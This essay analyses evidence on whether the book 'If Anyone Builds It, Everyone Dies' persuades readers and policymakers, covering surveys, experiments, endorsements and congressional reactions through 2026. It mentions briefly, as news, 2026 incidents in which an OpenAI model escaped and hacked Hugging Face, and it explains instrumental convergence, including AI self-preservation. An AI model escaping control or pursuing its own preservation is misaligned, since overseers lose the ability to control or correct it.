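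All the groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers moved further. They probably did so because the arguments were new to them, but a newcomer's first answer is also closer to a guess, which is easy to change. Confidence rose by 0.3 points on a five-point scale overall, and by 0.8 among people with little familiarity. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It could also mean that an hour with a fluent speaker makes a difficult subject feel clearer than it is.

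The audience was unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Nearly half said they had already heard a great deal about the subject or were experts. Only 16 of the 89 resembled the people on whom MIRI tested the book's text, who knew almost nothing about AI.

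A co-author of the book gave the talk and helped analyze the answers. The audience chose to come, and the 40 people who filled in only the first survey may have been less impressed than those who filled in both. There was no control group, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions twice or from guessing what the speaker hoped to hear. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. The survey measured the effect of the whole evening, so it can't separate the effect of the parables from that of the arguments, Soares's manner or Kestin's questions.

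### Four passages for AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did compare different kinds of writing. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics and 9 percent worked on AI safety. They rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four passages chosen at random:

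- a sober summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook
- a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- a WIRED news article about preventing the misuse of AI, which doesn't mention extinction and served as the baseline

Eighty-seven people continued past the reading. They became slightly more concerned, but the change wasn't statistically significant. The four passages had similar effects. Readers rated Russell's summary the most plausible and convincing. One participant complained that their passage had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

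The experiment was too small to show which kind of writing works best. Each passage had about 22 readers, so a simple comparison of two passages would more than half the time miss a difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). Most effects of reading a short text are smaller than that. The results do suggest that reading a passage for five minutes doesn't greatly change experts' views, whether the passage is vivid or sober.

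Field also found that 63 percent of the experts knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to pursue things like resources and self-preservation. Those who knew the term were less likely to think the risks were overstated. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. If so, a book that explains the idea in plain language could reduce skepticism. But people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary, so the worry may have come first.

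### Messages for the general public

Much larger experiments have found that a short text about extinction can slightly change what ordinary people believe. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

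In two of the experiments, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The evidence was weaker on a ten-point scale. Whatever they had read, people still thought immediate harms such as bias and job loss were more likely than catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that reading about extinction made people care less about those harms. This should reassure critics who fear that books like this one distract from them.

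*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer text. The researchers gave 97 Americans a packet called "Doomsday", made up of excerpts from three articles about severe risks from AI. Afterward the readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether people might lose control of AI, the question closest to the book's thesis. The finding about safety testing is also uncertain, because the researchers asked different questions about it before and after, always in the same order, and the second set may have drawn more negative answers regardless of the reading.

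The packet was a side test in a study of human-like language. Another 718 people read neutral articles, some describing how AI models "think" and others describing the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference. This suggests that describing machines as wanting things, which Miller and others criticize Yudkowsky and Soares for doing, does little by itself to persuade readers. But changing some phrases in a news article is a much milder treatment than 40 pages of following Sable's thoughts.

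Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think the book's title may put people off. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the ones in each set that were most and least likely to make them take an action such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. They suggest that a phrase like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention but also triggers a defense against thinking about death, so most people dismiss the message.

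They admit that they have no direct evidence of this defense with AI. Their method also compares messages with each other, so a message about extinction could do worse than one about children and still leave readers more worried than before. The test is therefore a good reason to doubt that extinction is the best subject for a petition drive, but a much weaker reason to think the book's title backfires.

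In a footnote to the same paper, Trippenbach and colleagues address a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They respond that viewers in 1983 knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the Second World War. Johnson made much the same point about Sable, that the story had no real event behind it.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which participants used a dial to show their reactions to a script. In the first round, the script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with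 the story of the OpenAI model that escaped and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about it, many were horrified, and talk of future dangers no longer seemed like fearmongering to them.

The firm gives no figures, and it also changed other parts of the script, adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. But the change in reaction fits what *The Day After* suggests. A general reader in September 2025 had to take Sable as pure invention, and the same chapters may persuade more people now.

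A small pilot study by Noah Wilson comes closest to testing parables. Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts: a report of what experts think, an explanation of how AIs take goals literally, an analogy about a young businessperson, or a story about people gradually losing control. Readers spent about three minutes on average, and 79 percent said they were more concerned afterward. The story scored highest for both concern and support for regulation, and the explanation of literal goals scored lowest.

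With 25 readers per text, those differences could easily be chance. Twenty of the readers were friends and family. Wilson also had no control group, and he asked people how much the text had changed their view without first asking what their view was. People who have just read a warning are likely to say that it worried them, if only to be polite. The result is only a reason to run a larger study. The research group AI Impacts had similar trouble when it polled Americans about a set of arguments for AI risk. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls the results "very confusing", and the group ended up running the poll four times.

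### Stories and fear

There is far more evidence from other subjects about narrative persuasion, in which a story rather than stated arguments changes people's beliefs or attitudes. In 2016 Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard combined the results of dozens of experiments and found that stories shift people's beliefs, attitudes and intentions slightly toward the view the story favors. One explanation is transportation, which means that readers absorbed in a story are less inclined to argue with it. If so, the Sable story should benefit more from this than the parables, whose narrator keeps reminding readers that they are reading a parable.

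In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled the results of studies on fear appeals, messages that warn of the harm people will suffer if they don't act. On average these messages worked, with an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, and they worked better when they also told people how to avoid the harm. This counts against the idea that people shut out frightening messages. But much of that research is about health, where the reader can stop smoking or get vaccinated. Yudkowsky and Soares warn of a danger that only governments can remove, so a reader may finish the book frightened but able to do little about it.

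Two recent studies show that a story can affect readers' feelings without changing what they support. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write a story about their own lives under a future policy. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, the story was about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In another, with 894, it was about a cyberattack on satellites. One control group read a fixed story on the same subject, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

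In both experiments, the personal stories made the risk feel closer than the fixed story did, by nearly 0.4 standard deviations. Compared with the fixed story, they also raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding by only 0.16.

A printed book can offer only fixed stories, and subtracting one comparison from the other gives a rough estimate of their effect. Fixed stories made the risk feel closer than unrelated writing did, by about 0.4 standard deviations for science funding and 0.5 for satellites. But they barely changed support for the policies, which was about 0.1 standard deviations lower for science funding and 0.1 higher for satellites. If the parables work the same way, readers could come away with a much more vivid sense of the danger and roughly the same opinion of a treaty.

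As in the Harvard survey, people who knew little about the subject changed their views more than others did. Ashkinaze and colleagues used control groups, so their result makes the Harvard pattern easier to believe.

The other study is about climate change. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) recruited American parents and had each read about two versions of the year 2050, one in which society had acted on the climate and one in which it hadn't. One group read a factual report, another read letters from an unnamed person living in 2050, and a third read letters that seemed to come from their own child, using the child's name, age and location.

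Letters from a stranger and letters from the parent's own child both raised parents' empathy with people in 2050 by more than half a point. Neither had a detectable effect on fear, support for climate policy or donations, and the child's letters did no better than the stranger's. On a seven-point scale, policy support was 0.01 points lower than the report group's with the stranger's letters and 0.05 points lower with the child's. Parents could give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, and the letters raised the share who gave by only 3 or 4 percentage points, which could be chance.

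The preregistered analysis covers the 1,654 parents who opened both futures, and more of them were in the report group (659) than in either letter group (515 and 480). The parents who remained in the letter groups may therefore have been unusually keen. That would normally make the letters look more effective than they were, but they still had no clear effect.

In an unplanned analysis, Powdthavee and colleagues found that the letters made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. They suggest that presenting two contrasting futures together may have made the better one look hard to reach. The Sable story could have a similar effect, since the book spends three chapters on how humanity loses and gives much less detail on how a treaty might come about.

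Tailoring a message may not make it more persuasive in politics either. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which AI persuaded people to temper their political views, but highly customized messages and long conversations did no better than a single basic argument. MIRI's *The Problem* makes the basic argument for AI risk without the book's parable about birds, and it could be just as persuasive as the book to anyone willing to read it.

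### An experiment on the parables

Nobody in these studies read a parable from the book. An experiment could start with the Correct-Nest parable, because the claim that follows it is short and definite, and because MIRI has already written a plain version of the argument. Researchers would randomly give each participant one of these pairs of texts, all the same length:

| First text | Second text | What it is for |
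|---|---|---|
| The bird parable | The argument about AI | The book's own method |
| A plain explanation of the parable's point | The argument about AI | Shows what telling it as a story adds |
| An unrelated story | The argument about AI | Shows what the argument does without help |
| The bird parable | An unrelated article | Shows what the parable does alone |
| An unrelated story | An unrelated article | Baseline |
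| An altered bird parable | The argument about AI | Shows whether readers follow the comparison |

The altered parable would change one detail, as Dennett suggests doing to test a thought experiment, so that the birds had raised and trained the other species themselves. A reader who weighs the comparison should then be less sure that an AI won't share human values. If readers of both versions were equally sure, the parable's charm or confident tone would be persuading them, and its similarity to the case of AI would have little effect.

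The texts would have to match in everything except the feature being tested. It would help to use language models to write variations on an argument in a consistent tone, style and format, as Argyle (2025) suggests. The researchers should also repeat the test with other parables, such as the aliens of chapter 4 and the alchemist, because a result from the bird parable alone might be due to something specific to that story.

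Participants would estimate how likely a very intelligent AI is to care about people and how likely extinction is, and say whether they support a treaty. They would also explain the argument in their own words and give the best objection they could think of. A parable might improve the explanations while making objections harder to find, and a single question about worry would not reveal either effect. To measure behavior, the researchers could give participants a small bonus to keep or donate. They should ask the main questions a week before the reading, so that participants are less likely to remember their answers, and again a month later.

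To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups, the experiment would need about 390 people in each group, or about 2,350 in total. If a quarter of them didn't return after a month, it would need to start with about 3,100. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people. The researchers should include everyone they assigned to a group in the analysis, even people who quit partway through. Somebody other than MIRI should run the experiment.

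Paying strangers to read six pages is different from selling them a book. Some readers enjoy the parables and others find them a chore, so their main effect may be on who reaches chapter 13. MIRI could test this by sending an edition without the parables to half of the people who request one of its free e-books. If it sent out 1,000 copies in total and half the readers replied, it could reliably detect a difference in opinion of about 0.25 standard deviations, and it would also learn which edition more people finished.

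## Sales, politicians and campaigning after publication

MIRI hoped the book would let people raise the subject of extinction from AI without embarrassment and convince policymakers that the danger was real. Both goals depended on many people hearing of the book first.

### Preorders and the bestseller lists

When Soares announced the book in May 2025, he said the publisher had told him that 10,000 preorders would give it a good chance of making the bestseller list, depending on the competition, and that 20,000 would be "a big deal". Preorders count toward first-week sales, which determine a book's ranking. Early preorders also affect how many copies the publisher prints and how prominently shops display them, so he especially wanted orders before the printings in mid-June and mid-July.

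One commenter, who had paid little attention to AI since GPT-3, had heard of the book from a terrified friend. The commenter asked why publication should wait four months if the threat was imminent. A MIRI employee answered that publishers don't work faster, that a typical schedule would have added 3 to 20 months, and that a self-published book would have reached a much smaller audience.

Other commenters disliked the cover, and one had at first thought the book was self-published. A former graphic designer posted three alternatives, but one commenter thought they made the book look like fiction, and another suggested testing covers on people who buy books at airports instead of on LessWrong users. An amateurish cover would be a particular problem for this book because its title already makes some people suspect that a crank wrote it.

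Yudkowsky and Soares offered two online events to people who preordered, and on release day MIRI suggested that supporters buy a few copies as Christmas gifts. The book made the New York Times bestseller lists for hardcover nonfiction and combined print and e-book nonfiction. MIRI had urged its supporters to buy early, so the listings partly reflect how well MIRI mobilized people who already agreed. The New Yorker and The Guardian also named the book among the best of the year, which is better evidence of interest beyond MIRI's supporters.

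The book's place on the bestseller list doesn't prove that it reached either preorder target, and MIRI didn't tell its donors at the end of 2025 how many copies had sold. Translations were "in the works" on release day, and the German edition was out by September 2026. Vintage scheduled a British paperback for about September 17 that year and billed the book as an instant New York Times bestseller.

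### What the endorsers praised

MIRI collected endorsements from an unusually wide range of people. The table lists nine that say something about what the endorser valued.

| Endorser | Background | What they single out |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Fry | Actor and writer | Analogies, metaphors and parables |
| Tim Urban | Author of the blog Wait But Why | Parables and clear explanations |
| Yishan Wong | Former chief executive of Reddit | A simple explanation of the risk |
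| Joan Feigenbaum | Computer scientist at Yale | Clear terms, and the phrase "grown, not crafted" |
| Yoshua Bengio | AI researcher and Turing Award winner | A scenario that raises critical questions |
| Vitalik Buterin | Co-founder of Ethereum | The basic case for why many people think superintelligence is uniquely risky |
| Fiona Hill | Former White House National Security Council official | The analysis that a powerful AI would have no need for humanity |
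| Emma Sky | Fellow in global affairs at Yale | The warning that even slight misalignment could be fatal |
| Suzanne Spaulding | Former Homeland Security under secretary | The seriousness of the issue |

Only Fry and Urban mention the parables, and both explain things to general audiences for a living. Hill, Sky and Spaulding are closest to the security-minded advisers MIRI most wanted to reach, and they praise the warning or the analysis. These quotations suggest that officials could recommend the book for reasons other than the parables, but MIRI picked them and they are very short, so they can't show that the parables failed to impress officials.

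Some of the endorsers also make much weaker claims than the one in the title. Spaulding, quoted on the book's website, says that the issue demands attention, which someone who put the risk at 2 percent could also say. Bengio writes about what AI "could" do, and Buterin describes what other people believe.

MIRI told its donors that the book's supporters included Whoopi Goldberg, the commentator Matt Yglesias and Steve Bannon, but did not say what any of them had liked about it. Bannon had invited Soares onto his podcast, War Room, by release day. Such a list is useful because almost any American can find somebody on it from their own side of politics. A commenter under *new endorsements for if anyone builds it everyone dies* wrote that the title makes people check whether a crank wrote the book, and that strong endorsements are one of the quickest ways to settle the question.

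In *Today might be my last birthday*, a campaigner similarly lists the endorsements among the things that make it easier to get governments to pay attention, along with Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize and the 2023 statement on extinction. All three let an official defer to someone respectable without having to follow the argument.

"Grown, Not Crafted", the title of chapter 2, seems to have spread further than any other part of the book. The Atlantic printed a long extract from the chapter, and by the end of 2025 MIRI was citing the phrase as an example of how the book's ideas were entering public discussion. The phrase is easy to repeat and, unlike the parable of the birds and their nests, needs no story to introduce it.

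### Private praise and a book held up in Congress

*New endorsements for if anyone builds it everyone dies* describes giving the manuscript, before publication, to members of Congress, people in the executive branch and their staff. Many declined to comment publicly, though they often praised it in private, and the book was supposed to end this public silence.

By the end of the year, MIRI reported that its conversations with policymakers were more productive than a year earlier, and that various members of Congress, whom it did not name, had said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. This is encouraging evidence of persuasion, but it closely resembles the private praise of the previous summer. Around the same time, MIRI's chief executive testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and one of its researchers spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory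 board. Officials clearly wanted to hear from MIRI, though its technical work on verifying an agreement may have led to these invitations as much as the book did.

The clearest public use of the book came in January 2026, when Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held it up at a congressional hearing. He said that AI companies weren't really focused on the issue it raised, recommended it, and added that "the title tells it all". He mentioned none of the book's parables or reasoning, so he apparently took away only the title, or at least thought it was enough for his colleagues.

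Sherman was worried about AI long before the book came out. In a 2007 speech, he said that engineered intelligence might be more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons. He described computers helping to design more intelligent computers, and dismissed the idea that a malevolent machine would be harmless because it was in a box. People on LessWrong were astonished to learn this. One said the community had dropped the ball by not looking for sympathetic politicians, having mostly ruled out political advocacy.

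The commenter who reported the hearing saw it as a clear success because someone in power could now hold up the book and point to it. Another replied only with a reference to Senator James Inhofe, who brought a snowball onto the Senate floor in 2015 to cast doubt on global warming. A prop gets a politician noticed whether or not there is a good argument behind it. Still, Sherman was willing to hold the book and say on the record what others had said only in private, as MIRI had wanted.

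### How MIRI judged the results

In its appeal to donors at the end of 2025, MIRI said that it seemed early to assess the book's impact with confidence, and that its goal was an adequate response to the danger rather than media coverage as such. It found it promising that millions of people had watched interviews with the authors, that mainstream reporting on AI now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, and that friends and strangers seemed more aware of the problem. Only the first of these signs is a number, and it doesn't measure how many viewers changed their minds.

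A potential donor asked which of MIRI's projects had been big successes and how MIRI could tell. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, answered that the book felt like a "slam dunk" but didn't say what result would have counted as a failure. The question was fair, because MIRI was trying to raise $6 million and expected to spend more on outreach than on research in 2026.

The podcast introduction to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, from half a year after the book came out, gives a different impression of the public conversation. It recalls the open letters and warnings of a few years earlier and says that people then moved on and used AI to plan their children's birthday parties. It presents Soares as someone who kept talking about extinction after almost everyone else had stopped. The introduction exaggerates, but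 its producers evidently expected listeners to recognize the description.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their September 2026 anniversary post with the bestseller list, the range of people who praised the book, and a politician, Sherman. MIRI had given its donors the same kinds of evidence, but without naming a politician. This evidence shows that the book got attention and made the subject somewhat easier to raise, but it is little help in estimating how many policymakers the book convinced.

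### What moved Congress in September 2026

By the anniversary, the summer's agent incidents had given politicians another reason to talk about AI, and some had already joined the discussion. On August 24, LawAI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, held a two-hour event about the incidents, where Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia gave the keynote (LawAI, 2026).

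Two weeks later, Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees backed him up. Three days afterward, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu was promoting a bipartisan bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

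The last of these is very close to what the book asks for, at least within one country. But Solender attributes the alarm to the Anthropic employees and never mentions the book. House Republican leaders showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent, and the House had only four working days left before the November election.

The subject still wasn't respectable everywhere. One senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender that people who bring extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. In November the blogger Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, described a book talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the tech industry. When Wennerberg asked why people worried about extinction and people protesting against data centers had so little to do with each other, the audience laughed. They had come to hear a skeptic,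 so their laughter is weak evidence of what the general public thinks, but they already distrusted AI companies and might have been allies.

Wennerberg thinks the insiders are partly to blame. One Anthropic employee put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent as if sharing a fun fact, and another researcher buried an estimated 20 percent chance of catastrophe within a year under dry qualifications. Wennerberg says the protesters who warn on posters that AI will kill us all are at least clear, and Yudkowsky and Soares could claim the same for their title.

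### The Zeteo essay

On September 15, the left-leaning news site Zeteo published an essay by Soares (2026) in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, with a reply by Marx due the next day. Soares opens with his conclusion that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, "the most likely outcome" is that everyone on Earth will die.

That wording includes the condition that the title leaves out. Soares had already said "the most likely outcome" to Yascha Mounk, so the phrase doesn't show that the events of 2026 made him less certain. But he now gives a different first reason to take him seriously. The book often begins with a parable, while Soares begins with the AI company employees who had just resigned or sounded the alarm, and asks why the companies don't stop if they are so worried.

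In 2024 MIRI hadn't expected to win over most AI experts. Two years later, one of its leaders could cite them in his second paragraph. Citing experts is a stronger opening than a story about aliens for readers who doubt that any serious person believes such things. It may work less well on conservatives, since those in that summer's focus groups were unmoved by warnings from AI company leaders.

Soares also calls the now-mainstream view among researchers, that there is "at least a 10% chance of human extinction", a slightly weaker version of his own. The difference is larger than he suggests, because someone who puts the chance at 10 percent expects humanity to survive, while Soares expects extinction. Both might still support the same treaty, but the researchers' warnings are much stronger evidence of a serious danger than of the claim in the book's title.

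### Separating the book from the events

The dates are some evidence that the book alone wasn't enough to make members of Congress call for action. Between September 2025 and the following spring, after the book came out and before the agents escaped, it became a bestseller, members of Congress praised it to MIRI in private, and Sherman held it up in public. Dozens of members called for action only later, within days of a single resignation.

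However, the book may have made the eventual response larger. A congressional aide who had read the book in January would have understood the news in July more quickly, and possibly nobody would have mentioned the book.

National opinion polls would be unlikely to detect the book's direct effect. If it had sold a million copies in the United States and changed every buyer's mind, that would be about 0.4 percent of American adults, and a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The interviews reached more people, but if ten million American adults had watched one and a tenth of them had been persuaded, the result would be the same. A rise in agreement with the book large enough to show up in a poll would have to come mostly from something else, or from journalists and politicians repeating its ideas to people who had never heard of it.

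Politicians' public statements are a better place to look. Sherman's gesture inspired a LessWrong user to have Anthropic's Claude research what each member of Congress had said about advanced AI. That was before the summer, so someone could repeat the research to see who has changed position since. Members who used the book's phrases or proposals before May 2026 would be the most likely to have learned something from it, because after that the same words might have come from the news.

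Events also drew attention to the book. In his *Book Review* of November 2026, Jeremy Williams says that he had been reading about AI all year and that this title wasn't on his list, but he picked it up anyway, fourteen months after publication. In *P(doom)*, the software developer Ronacher (2026) describes how one employee's estimate went viral in September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic then published an essay on slowing down, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk both endorsed. With the heads of three AI companies talking about pacing development, editors needed someone to explain the fear behind it.

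Zeteo's editor introduced Soares's essay by citing that week's warnings and described him as co-author of a New York Times bestseller. The warnings prompted Zeteo to run an essay, and the book was a good part of why it asked Soares to write it.
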